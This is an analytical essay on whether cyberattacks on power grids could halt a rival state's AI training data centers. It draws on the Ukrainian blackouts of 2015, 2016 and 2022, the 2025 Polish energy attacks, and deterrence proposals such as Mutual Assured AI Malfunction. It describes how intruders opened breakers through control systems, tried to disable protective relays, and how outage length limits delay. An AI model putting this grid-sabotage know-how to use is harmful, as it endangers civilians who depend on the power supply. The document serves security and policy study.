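# Cyberattacks on power grids as a precedent for halting AI data centers

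## Why anyone would cut power to an AI data center

Companies train the largest AI models in data centers that hold tens of thousands of specialized chips and use as much electricity as a town. Many of these data centers get their electricity from the public grid, so a government that wanted to stop another country's AI project could cut off the power instead of attacking the computers. States have already blacked out parts of other countries' grids by bombing them. Since December 2015, when intruders cut the power to parts of western Ukraine for a few hours, states have also caused blackouts by hacking.

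An attacker can stop a data center's chips by interrupting the public power supply it draws on (the *grid route*) or by attacking its own buildings, equipment or computers (the *direct route*). Iran took the direct route in March 2026, when its drones struck three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), this was the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. The two routes differ in who else loses power, and perhaps in how the law treats them.

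### The enforcement problem

A government might consider cutting power to a rival's AI data center if it believes the rival is training a model that a treaty forbids, or one that the government considers too dangerous to exist. It might turn to this option after protesting, imposing sanctions and ending chip sales have all failed to stop the training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI. In *TIME* in 2023, he called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* quotes his view that the moratorium's members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Few governments would start with an airstrike against a state with nuclear weapons. Interfering with the power supply is an option between sanctions and airstrikes.

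MAIM, the acronym in MIRI's title, stands for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The term comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might develop new weapons fast enough to dominate everyone else, and might even neutralize their nuclear arsenals. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise that it would hold back. But frontier AI projects are easy to damage, because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in halls too large and hot to put underground easily. According to the paper, rivals will therefore threaten to sabotage any project that seems close to superintelligence,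 which gives each side a reason not to race.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe MAIM as preemption, in which a rival disrupts the project before it succeeds. They argue that the threat works even if the victim can't prove who disrupted the project. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no human researchers involved.

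Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to communicate an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses in rising order of severity. Cyberattacks on "datacenters or corresponding power plants" are on one rung, and physical attacks on either are on another. The ladder ranks actions by their means and does not distinguish between the two targets. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ranks measures that China might take against American AI in much the same way. It puts covert damage to a grid connection on the same step as covert damage to a data center, and it puts missile strikes on grid infrastructure and on data centers together on a higher step.

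This ranking may not be right. A government will probably judge a cyberattack by its consequences, and blacking out a region has more of them than halting a single cluster. Hendrycks and Khoja supply some evidence for this when they argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. They observe that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, and that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. If that threat has protected the grid, it also deters anyone who would attack the grid to halt a data center.

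### Doubts about sabotage

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda published two months after the proposal, treats it as one of four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The agenda lists interfering with a data center's power supply as a possible method of sabotage, along with poisoning training data, disrupting chip manufacturing and physical attack. It leaves open how effective any of these would be.

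Much of their doubt is about whether a state could notice a dangerous project and stop it within the rival's breakout time, which is the time the rival needs to advance secretly past the permitted level of capability. A training run on many thousands of chips is fairly easy to notice and disrupt, but if the dangerous step were only a modest amount of further training on an existing model, there might be no warning. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, raises the related worry that rivals who can count each other's chips and data centers may still misjudge each other's progress.

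Barnett and Scher also ask whether sabotage works more than once. Each side will strengthen its defenses, and each attack uses up a method, so the methods could eventually run out. This problem seems more serious for computer intrusions than for physical attacks, because a utility that finds intruders in its systems can change those systems, while its overhead lines remain in place. They also question whether leaders would carry out sabotage, since most historical examples come from wartime.

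Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because that state has to spend money and effort protecting its project, which slows it down and reveals its intentions. Their point about cost is reasonable, but they in effect concede the point about repetition, because a protected project is harder to sabotage the next time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

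An AI company can guard its own network and staff, but it usually doesn't own the grid. Krejsa estimates in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future* that only 10 to 20 percent of the American electricity system falls under federal cybersecurity oversight, and he calls the grid the "strategic chokepoint" of the AI race. As clusters become harder to attack, the grid may become the easier target. This is probably the best argument for taking grid attacks seriously as a way to halt AI data centers, although a company can respond by building its own power plant.

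Some of the preparation has already happened, though AI was not the stated motive. The American Security Project recounts a February 2024 warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that China had kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years, with the aim of disrupting them in a conflict over Taiwan. Krejsa predicts that AI will make China readier to take risks with such access.

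The replies of 2026 leave the question of repeated sabotage open. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They say this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Others would rather make sabotage less attractive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the research organization RAND, propose making the AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks, though Barnett and Scher fear that such resilience would undo deterrence by sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint,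 and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that they need not start a preventive conflict. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) takes a harder line and recommends that Washington commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, to attacks on AI infrastructure.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China then mounts attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The chance of the delay, whether or not the United States backs down, is 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6). These are one analyst's judgments, and he doesn't examine in detail what a given attack would physically do, which for an attack on the grid depends on engineering.

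### From the power plant to the chips

A power plant generates electricity at a moderate voltage, and a transformer, a machine that changes voltage, raises it to hundreds of thousands of volts for transmission. The higher voltage reduces the power lost as heat in the line. The power a line carries is roughly voltage times current (*P = VI*), while the power it loses as heat is the square of the current times the line's resistance (*I²R*). At ten times the voltage, the same power needs a tenth of the current, and the line loses a hundredth as much.

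The transmission network carries power over long distances on high-voltage lines. These lines meet at substations, where transformers change the voltage and operators switch lines on and off. The distribution network then delivers power to homes and businesses at lower voltages. A very large data center often connects to the transmission network instead, through a substation built for it.

Circuit breakers, which cut the current in a line, do the switching. Some trip automatically when they detect a fault. Operators can also open and close breakers from a distant control room, through a computer system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) or simply the control system.

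If an attacker causes a blackout by opening breakers, someone can restore power by closing them again, by hand if necessary. Replacing a wrecked large power transformer is harder, because these machines can weigh hundreds of tons and manufacturers build them to order.

The ladder's phrase "corresponding power plants" fits an interconnected grid badly, because all the plants feed a common network and none corresponds to a particular customer. Operators hold enough generating capacity in reserve to cover the sudden loss of a big plant, so shutting down the one nearest a data center might not interrupt the data center's supply. To cut power to one site, an attacker has to interrupt the lines or substations that feed it or bring down the grid of a whole region. The phrase does fit a data center with an on-site plant that supplies it in normal operation, but that plant is part of the data center's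 own equipment, so attacking it means attacking the data center directly.

The location of a fault also determines who else loses power. A fault far upstream can cut off a city, while one at a substation that serves only the data center affects no other customer. The second case still counts as the grid route if the substation belongs to the public network, but its effects are close to those of an attack on the data center itself.

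### What is different about a training cluster

An ordinary data center runs websites, payments and company records on general-purpose processors. *Data Center Warfare*, an essay on defending AI infrastructure, puts the power demand of such a center at twenty megawatts or more, about what fifteen to twenty thousand American homes use. A training cluster, the linked chips in one or more data centers that train a model together, can contain over 100,000 graphics processors. At a kilowatt or a little more each, including cooling and networking, they would draw more than a hundred megawatts.

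An ordinary data center handles many small, largely unrelated tasks, and if it fails, its operator can often send them to another site. A training run is a single task spread over all the chips, which exchange results at every step, so losing some of them can hold up the rest. Unlike a hospital's records system, though, a training run has no customers waiting for answers, so it can stop for a day and resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state.

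Krejsa expects a growing share of computing to go to inference, which means running finished models for users, rather than to training. Training sites tend to be huge and remote, while inference sites are more numerous and closer to users. Cutting power to one site might interrupt a model's training, but it would do little to stop the use of a finished model that runs in dozens of cities.

### What decides whether it works

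A crude formula helps to show what matters. Let *T* be the length of the outage and *B* the time that the data center can run without the grid, on batteries and standby generators. If *T* is shorter than *B*, the project loses nothing. If it is longer, the delay is roughly

*D = (T − B) + L + R*

where *L* is the work done since the last checkpoint, which the operator has to repeat, and *R* is the time it takes to restart the cluster. Operators who see their fuel running low can save first, and then *L* is close to zero.

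Delaney's threshold for a delay that counts was six months, or about 180 days. If a typical blackout cost a project one day, the attacker would need some 180 of them, against a utility that was learning from each. So the grid route needs either outages that last for months or a capacity for repetition that Barnett and Scher have reason to doubt. (It might need much less if a short delay at the right moment was enough, for instance while negotiators finished an agreement.)

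The formula does not include the effect on other customers. The data center runs on its own supply until time *B* has passed, while most homes and businesses on the same lines have no power. To hurt the project, an attacker must keep the power off for longer than *B*, and civilians go without power for that whole time unless the damaged equipment serves only the data center. Anything that lengthens *T*, such as a ruined transformer, also prolongs their outage.

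To cut the power lawfully in wartime, an attacker would have to show that the grid, or the part it attacked, was a military objective and that the expected harm to civilians was not excessive. In peacetime, a government might call the blackout a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. The government would have to name the law that the other state was breaking, and there may not be one without a treaty that forbids the training.

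## The Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and switched off dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a computer program switched off a transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the capital and its surroundings lost power for just over an hour.

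The 2015 and 2016 blackouts in Ukraine were the first publicly known to have been caused by cyberattacks. They give some idea of how long hackers can keep the power off without damaging heavy equipment. This duration is *T* in the formula for the delay to an AI project. The 2016 attack may also have been a failed attempt to cause a much longer outage.

### How the 2015 attack unfolded

The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months before the power went out, according to E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's center for sharing information about threats, produced the analysis with the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists. The intruders entered the companies' office networks, then used stolen employee credentials to reach the control systems. Each of the three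 companies managed its grid with a different system, so the intruders had to learn all three. The investigators believe, with high confidence, that the intruders also rehearsed parts of the attack on their own equipment.

On 23 December the attackers struck all three companies within 30 minutes and opened circuit breakers through the control systems while the operators were locked out. They needed no flaw in the software, because opening breakers is a feature of such systems, Robert Lee and Tim Conway write in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial control systems, and Conway works at SANS. Both investigated the attack at the time and helped write E-ISAC's analysis. They say the Ukrainian companies had firewalls and antivirus software, but the operators had no way to detect or prevent a takeover of the controls.

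The intruders then tried to slow the repair. They erased computers and ruined devices that pass commands from the control room to the substations. They also arranged for the backup power to fail in the buildings of at least one company. Thousands of bogus calls tied up a call center. The investigators first thought the calls were meant to stop customers from reporting outages, but later thought it more likely that the attackers just wanted to frustrate the customers.

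In the 2015 blackout, attackers opened the breakers by operating the control systems. They also used a wiper, malicious software that destroys data, but it only delayed the recovery. Some accounts, including De Tomas Colatin's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, say the wiper caused the blackout, an explanation E-ISAC rejects. The difference affects how long the outage lasts, because opening a breaker through the control system leaves the breaker, the line and the transformer intact.

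It is now well established that hackers caused the 2015 blackout. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) relies on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organizations, and US officials could not review the technical evidence themselves. The SANS investigators had doubts at first, since utilities sometimes blame outages on unrelated malware. They changed their minds after seeing technical data from the attack and rate the Ukrainian government's claim as confirmed.

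Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within about a week, according to Fortune's *Ukraine Utility Cyber Attack Wider Than First Reported* (2016), and the US government later did too. The motive is less clear. De Tomas Colatin thinks the attackers most likely wanted to test a remote operation against Ukraine's energy infrastructure, and E-ISAC calls their reason for choosing these three companies an open question.

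### What the customers lost

CISA and E-ISAC both report that about 225,000 customers lost power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* puts the figure at more than 230,000 residents, with outages of up to six hours in some areas. A utility customer is an account, which often covers a whole household, so the number of people without power was probably well above either figure.

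Ukraine's energy ministry estimated that the attack left up to 73 megawatt-hours undelivered, about 0.015 percent of the country's daily consumption. A 100-megawatt training cluster uses that much in about 44 minutes. E-ISAC rates the attack's effect on the power system as low, though it supposes that the affected companies would rate it high or critical. By comparison, saboteurs had damaged four transmission lines into Crimea a month earlier, and about 1.6 million people there lost power.

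Accounts differ on which power company lost 30 substations, seven at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts. According to E-ISAC, Kyivoblenergo, which supplies the region around Kyiv, lost them for three hours. Other accounts give the same figures for Prykarpattyaoblenergo, which supplies the Ivano-Frankivsk region in the west. Both companies are unlikely to have lost the same number at each voltage, so one of these attributions is probably a mistake. E-ISAC's looks better founded, because it seems to be based on what Kyivoblenergo told its customers. Early press coverage, including Fortune's, concentrated on Prykarpattyaoblenergo, which may be why the figures were attributed to that company.

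E-ISAC also gives a total of "at least 27" substations for all three companies, the third being Chernivtsioblenergo in the southwest. The full count must be higher if one company lost 30, and the investigators thought 27 was too low. Lee and Conway now put the total at more than 50, which fits if the other two companies lost 20 or more between them.

### Power back in hours, automation gone for a year

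The companies stopped using their control systems and restored power by hand. Staff at the substations closed the breakers that the intruders had opened, which they knew how to do from earlier lightning strikes and equipment failures. Lee and Conway attribute the six-hour recovery largely to operators who still remembered how to run a grid manually, and think people often misread it as a success for the companies' defenses.

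The companies then had to do without automation for almost a year. CISA found all three still working under "constrained operations" two months after the attack. The attackers had damaged the communication devices at the substations beyond recovery, whereas technicians can rebuild an erased computer if they have a backup. Replacing such devices at many sites takes time, and a utility may not have enough spares (E-ISAC advises utilities to consider how many they would need). In the meantime, dispatchers couldn't switch the affected substations from the control room, so even a routine fault could require someone on site.

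A data center on these networks would have been without grid power only until the utility closed the breakers, whether remotely or by sending a technician. So *T* was at most six hours, even though the companies needed many months to repair their systems. A data center with more than six hours of its own power could have kept running throughout.

An attacker would need 720 such outages to reach Delaney's six-month threshold, even if the cluster had no backup power, not counting time lost to repeated work and restarts. The Ukrainian attackers had also made an early repeat harder for themselves, because they couldn't use the remote link to a substation to open its breakers again while that link was broken.

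### The automated attack of 2016

The second attack targeted a substation of Ukrenergo, which runs Ukraine's national transmission network. *Industroyer*, an entry in the cyber law database of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia, puts the loss at about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption at the time. An attack on a single transmission substation could have this effect because it feeds many smaller substations.

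This time the attackers had installed a program that opened the breakers at a preset time, with nobody at the controls. The Slovak security firm ESET, which discovered the program, called it Industroyer, and Dragos called it CRASHOVERRIDE. According to E-ISAC and SANS, ESET thought it highly probable that the attackers had used the program in Kyiv. Dragos' report *CRASHOVERRIDE* treats this as fact.

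According to Lee and Conway, the switching in 2015 took 20 people 45 minutes, and the new program could do similar work in 45 seconds. It could also communicate with types of equipment that the Kyiv substation did not have. Dragos concluded that its makers designed it as a framework for attacking other countries' grids, and Lee and Conway believe attackers could have scaled it up to every transmission substation in the world that had the same equipment. An attacker would first have had to get into each substation's network.

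*Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes the direct effects as "rather unimpressive" compared with what the malware could have done. The attackers may have only been testing it, a possibility CCDCOE's entry mentions because they left many of the program's functions unused. They may also have been attempting something much worse and made a mistake.

### Were the attackers trying to destroy equipment?

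Joe Slowik, a researcher at Dragos, argued for the second explanation in a 2019 reassessment. His case concerns protective relays, which measure the current in a line and signal a breaker to open if the current becomes dangerous. Without working relays, a surge can damage transformers and other equipment.

In Slowik's reconstruction, the program first opened the breakers, which caused the blackout. About an hour later, a wiper disabled the computers the staff used to monitor the substation. The program then tried to disable some of the protective relays. By then the staff would have been hurrying to restore power by hand, which had kept the 2015 outage short, and without their screens they might not have noticed that the relays were not working. When they closed the breakers, current would have flowed through the unprotected equipment and damaged it.

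SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* quotes his estimate that physical damage could have extended the outage to "months or longer". The outage would also have affected a wider area than in 2015, because the attackers targeted so many transmission devices.

None of this happened. The part of the program meant to disable the relays contained errors and failed. The attackers also tried to disrupt hundreds of control devices but reached fewer than they intended. The staff may also have acted too quickly for the attack to succeed, since they restored power little more than an hour after the breakers opened.

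It is fairly certain that the attackers tried to disable the relays, because investigators found a tool for doing so. It is less certain that they wanted to destroy equipment. They might only have wanted to prolong the repair, since a careful operator who found the relays disabled would probably check them before restoring power. Slowik's best evidence against this reading is that the attackers first took away the screens on which staff might have seen the problem, which made little sense if the aim was to make them pause. But the intent to destroy equipment is still an inference from the program and the traces it left. Dragos itself writes of the attackers' "most-likely intention", and CCDCOE considers the purpose unclear.

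It is even more doubtful that the plan would have worked without the errors. Slowik concedes that transmission networks have many other safeguards, and that it is unclear how effective the malware would have been if it had run as intended. A missing relay also matters only if there is a surge, and restoring power doesn't always produce a dangerous one. So the "months or longer" is an estimate of what might have followed if several things had gone right for the attackers. The longest outage that either attack caused was six hours.

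### Why automation did not lengthen the outage

The second attack was technically more advanced than the first, and its outage was shorter.

| | December 2015 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | More than six months of access; intruders learned three companies' control systems | Access gained in advance; purpose-built malware with a preset start time |
| Switching | About 20 people over 45 minutes | A program, able to do the job in 45 seconds |
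| Scale | Three distribution companies, more than 50 substations, about 225,000 customers | One transmission substation, about a fifth of Kyiv's consumption at the time |
| Outage | One to six hours | A little over an hour |
| Lasting damage | Automation lost for almost a year | No known physical damage; the attempt to disable protective relays failed |

Automation opened the breakers faster but did not make them harder to close, and the length of an outage depends on how long it takes to close them again.

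Automation could still lengthen an outage indirectly, by letting a few attackers switch off more substations than the repair crews can reach. Suppose that *N* substations are off, that the utility has *C* crews, and that each crew needs *h* hours to travel to a substation and restore it. The last customers then get their power back after roughly

*T = N × h / C*

If a utility has ten crews and each takes an hour to restore power at a substation, it needs five hours to restore 50 substations. The number of crews is invented, but the result is close to what happened in 2015. Restoring one substation takes an hour, roughly as it did in 2016. To keep the last customers without power for two days, attackers would have to switch off 480 substations. Even then, the utility could spare an important customer most of the wait by sending a crew to that customer's substation first.

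The formula is too simple for very large attacks. If enough transmission lines open at once, the whole grid can collapse, and operators then have to restart power plants and reconnect regions step by step, which can take much longer than closing breakers. Neither Ukrainian attack came near that point. The formula also assumes that the equipment still works when the crew arrives. If Slowik is right, the attackers tried to destroy equipment because they knew that opening breakers would cut power for only hours.

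### What may not carry over to other grids

E-ISAC's investigators found nothing in the 2015 attack that was inherently specific to Ukrainian infrastructure, though they said the impact might differ elsewhere. CCDCOE notes that Ukraine's grid uses industrial technology similar to what is common around the world. Some writers have called Ukraine a special case because its grid dates from Soviet times and contains Russian parts, so Russian attackers knew the equipment well. The infrastructure was also in poor condition, corruption was widespread, and Russia and Ukraine were already fighting.

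Lee and Conway recall their frustration in early 2016 when Americans said that such an attack couldn't happen to them. Lee's company sells protection against these attacks, so he has an interest in disagreeing, but he seems to be right that attackers could get in. Lee and Conway think that the mandatory security standards for the North American high-voltage grid would have forced the attackers to change their approach, but that the attackers would have adapted. The 2015 attack was also on distribution companies, and much of the American distribution network lies outside those standards.

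Ukraine's unusual features mostly affected how easily an attacker could break in. The length of an outage depends above all on the people who restore power. The Ukrainian companies had enough automation for an intruder to open breakers at many substations remotely, but they still had staff who could work without it. A utility that has relied on automation for decades, with fewer field crews and longer distances between substations, might take considerably longer to restore power. On the other hand, a richer utility may have more spare parts and more alternative routes for power.

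The 2016 attack is probably the closer precedent for a large AI data center. If the site has its own substation, an attacker might need to switch off only that one. With only one substation to restore, a crew could restore power about as fast as Ukrenergo did, unless equipment was damaged.

Utilities have also learned from the two attacks. Ukrenergo overhauled its computer systems in 2017 and set up a center for responding to cyber incidents. Lee and Conway say that an operator who detects tampering might reasonably switch off a line to protect the equipment. Such caution could make the next outage somewhat longer, because a crew that has heard of the 2016 attempt may inspect the protective relays before closing any breaker.

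## Russian cyber operations against power systems since 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and has since attacked the country's electricity supply with hackers, missiles and drones. The hackers have caused one publicly known blackout, in October 2022. Missiles and drones have hit the grid thousands of times and destroyed so much generating capacity that Ukraine has had to ration electricity.

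Russia has more publicly known experience of blacking out power grids by hacking than any other state. If its hackers achieved little even in wartime, other states might also struggle to use hacking to keep a data center without power. But some possible reasons for Russia's poor results might not apply to an attack on an AI project.

### One failure and one blackout in 2022

In April 2022 hackers tried to install a new version of Industroyer, the program behind the 2016 blackout, at a Ukrainian energy company. Ukraine's computer emergency team stopped them, according to ESET. The hackers belonged to Sandworm, which Western intelligence agencies identify as a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Investigators also blame Sandworm for the 2015 and 2016 blackouts.

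Sandworm succeeded in cutting power six months later. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the operation, which the security firm Mandiant investigated. The intruders had entered the victim's network by June 2022 and may have had access to its control system for up to three months. On 10 October they probably used that system to open circuit breakers at substations, and the power went out. Two days later they erased data from computers in the victim's office network.

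Also on 10 October, Russia began several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the victim's city. The hackers may have had their tools ready three weeks earlier, so they could have been waiting for the strikes. Proska and colleagues say they lack the evidence to establish a link. They also note that the wiper did not affect the control system, even though the intruders had been removing their traces from it. They suggest that different teams within the operation may not have been coordinating. If so, close coordination with the missile forces seems less likely.

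Nobody has published the length of the blackout or the number of people it affected. Ukrainian companies and officials usually withhold such details because Russia could use them to judge how well an attack worked, according to The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023). Mandiant's Nathan Brubaker told The Record that investigators couldn't separate the effects of the hack from the day's other events. The missile strikes had led to emergency shutdowns lasting several hours. So the *T* of this attack is unknown, and some of the customers might have lost power that day even without the hack.

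### Wipers and spies

Investigators have not publicly traced any later Ukrainian blackout to hackers, though attempts continued. In September 2023 Ukrainian officials said they had caught Fancy Bear, another GRU group, trying to attack an important energy facility.

Sandworm has mostly destroyed data. ESET found that the group used data-wiping malware at a Ukrainian energy company on 25 January 2024. Such an attack can disrupt a company's work for weeks without opening any circuit breakers. ESET investigated more than ten data-destroying incidents in 2025 that it attributes to Sandworm, almost all in Ukraine. Its researchers thought these attacks, which also hit government bodies, logistics firms and the grain trade, were meant to weaken Ukraine's economy, according to The Insider's *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion*.

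Other groups sometimes break in first and hand their access to Sandworm. A group that researchers call UAC-0099 broke into a grain logistics company on 16 July 2025, and Sandworm destroyed the company's data on 17 September. *Russian-aligned spies upgrade malware used in attacks on Ukrainian transport, energy firms* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in June 2026 ESET found UAC-0099's spying software at a Ukrainian energy company. That intrusion may have been preparation for sabotage or only espionage, and the victim would have trouble telling which.

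### Poland, 29 December 2025

The largest known operation outside Ukraine took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, during a spell of snowstorms and low temperatures. Hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national teams for responding to computer attacks. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* calls the operation the first major coordinated attack on small, scattered sources of electricity.

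No customer lost power. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers ruined devices that the distribution companies used to monitor and control the sites, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too. It says that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time.

Dragos wrote that the attackers disabled some equipment "beyond repair" (The Hacker News, 2026). As in 2015, the damage was to remote-control devices, not heavy machinery.

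At the large heat and power plant, the attackers tried to erase the company's computers. ESET says they deployed three versions of their wiper in one day, rewriting it after each failure, and that its own security software probably blocked all three. ESET sells that software, but CERT Polska also credits security software with stopping the attack. It isn't clear that erasing the computers would have stopped the plant. ESET found nothing in the wiper aimed at industrial equipment, though the attackers could have had other tools for that.

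A senior Polish minister said the country had come "very close" to a blackout. But according to the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026), Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the transmission network was never under threat. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claims that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, but CERT Polska's figure of almost half a million is for heating customers. The technical findings seem to fit Tusk's account best.

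### The second heat and power plant

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed what had happened at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At about seven in the morning, the attackers shut down its steam turbine and water treatment system. The operators started restoring the plant about half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network, and the stoppage was short. No customers lost heat or electricity.

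Hackers attacked two heat and power plants in Poland and briefly stopped one of them. The Polish government had reported the attacks in January but said they had no negative consequences.

The operators did not realize at first that they had been attacked. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the company assumed that the contractors' engineers had made a mistake, and it reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and investigated anyway. The investigation took more than three months.

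A government trying to stop an AI project could run into the same problem. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter a rival that can't prove who was responsible, but the rival presumably has to know that it was sabotage. A company that blames a contractor will repair the fault and keep training. The attacker could claim responsibility, but it would then lose the deniability that makes a cyberattack attractive.

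### FSB or GRU?

ESET attributes the wiper used in Poland to Sandworm with medium confidence. The program resembles one that ESET firmly attributes to the group, and Sandworm has a long record of spying on Polish energy companies. But ESET also notes that Sandworm had usually hidden its work in Poland, for instance by disguising destruction as attempted extortion. Dragos, which calls the group ELECTRUM, also blames it with moderate confidence.

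CERT Polska found that the servers and hijacked routers the attackers used largely matched the infrastructure of a different group, known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which has links to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). Nobody had publicly attributed a destructive attack to that group before. CERT Polska also compared the wiper with Sandworm's earlier programs and found the similarities too weak to establish whether Sandworm was responsible.

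These findings may be compatible, because the investigators relied on different evidence. ESET could not see how the attackers got in, and suggests another group might have done the early work and then handed over to Sandworm, as UAC-0099 has done in Ukraine. CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm took part.

Tusk blamed groups linked to the Russian services on 15 January 2026, but Britain and the European Union did not formally blame Centre 16, the FSB's signals intelligence arm, until 13 July. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* refers to sabotage at heat and power "plants", in the plural, whereas CERT Polska's August analysis does not attribute the attack on the smaller plant to anyone. Poland supported the attribution and spoke of violations of international law, but the Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) doesn't name the rule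 that Russia broke. President Putin had called European accusations of sabotage and cyberattacks baseless a month before the attribution, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

### The bombardment of Ukraine's grid

Russia had carried out 5,796 strikes on Ukraine's energy grid by February 2026, according to a study by Green Deal Ukraine that UA.News summarizes in *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. If the count starts with the invasion in February 2022, that is about four strikes a day.

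At the worst point of the winter of 2025–26, Ukraine's conventional power plants could supply only 10.5 to 12 gigawatts, against an estimated peak demand of about 18. The difference of 6 to 7.5 gigawatts would run 60 to 75 training clusters of 100 megawatts each, though imports and renewable generation may have covered part of that gap. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia turns to new tactics to destroy Ukraine's energy grid this winter* reports that Russia destroyed 9 gigawatts of generating capacity over that autumn and winter.

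The strikes intensified again in the autumn of 2026. Ukraine's energy ministry counted around 200 hits on power facilities from 5 to 11 October, and on 14 October Russia targeted 26 facilities in a single attack. The year's largest attack on the energy system came on 3 November. It reached ten regions and stopped generation at three thermal power plants owned by DTEK, the country's biggest private energy company, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* (2026).

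Crews can quickly repair the damage from many of these hits. An energy official told The Kyiv Independent that crews can restore a damaged power line within 24 hours, while substations need more complex repairs. But crews often can't work safely during air-raid alerts, and Russia can hit the same line again the next day. Bombing can therefore continue as long as the attacker has missiles and drones and the defender can't shoot enough of them down, whereas Barnett and Scher feared that sabotage would use up its methods.

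During this campaign, on 2 December 2026, hackers replaced the home page of DTEK's Kyiv distribution company with propaganda, a day after a large strike on the capital. They reached only the website, and Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*, found no indication that the hack affected the distribution of electricity. Residents lost the page where they looked up the schedule of power cuts caused by the missile strikes, on a day when some of them had electricity for only two or three hours.

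Scheduled outages can also make it harder to halt an AI data center by attacking the grid. When a country is short of electricity, its grid operators can choose who loses power, and a government that considered an AI project vital could supply the data center before households. An attacker could therefore destroy gigawatts of generating capacity across a country and still fail to stop one 100-megawatt cluster.

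### Attacks that nobody hears about

Hacking is hard to compare with bombing because much of it stays secret. Mandiant's account of the October 2022 blackout appeared 13 months later. Investigators could reconstruct the attack on the smaller Polish plant only because one router had kept its records after the attackers reset it, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. If the company's first explanation had stood, the incident would have been recorded as a contractor's error. Utilities also have little reason to publicize an intrusion they stopped early.

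The true number of operations is therefore higher than the known number, but it's hard to say how this distorts the comparison. Hacking has worked better than it seems if the unreported operations caused blackouts, and worse if they failed. A cyberattack that cut off power to millions of people for days could hardly have gone unnoticed, although in wartime Ukraine people might have blamed the outage on missiles.

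### Have defenders improved?

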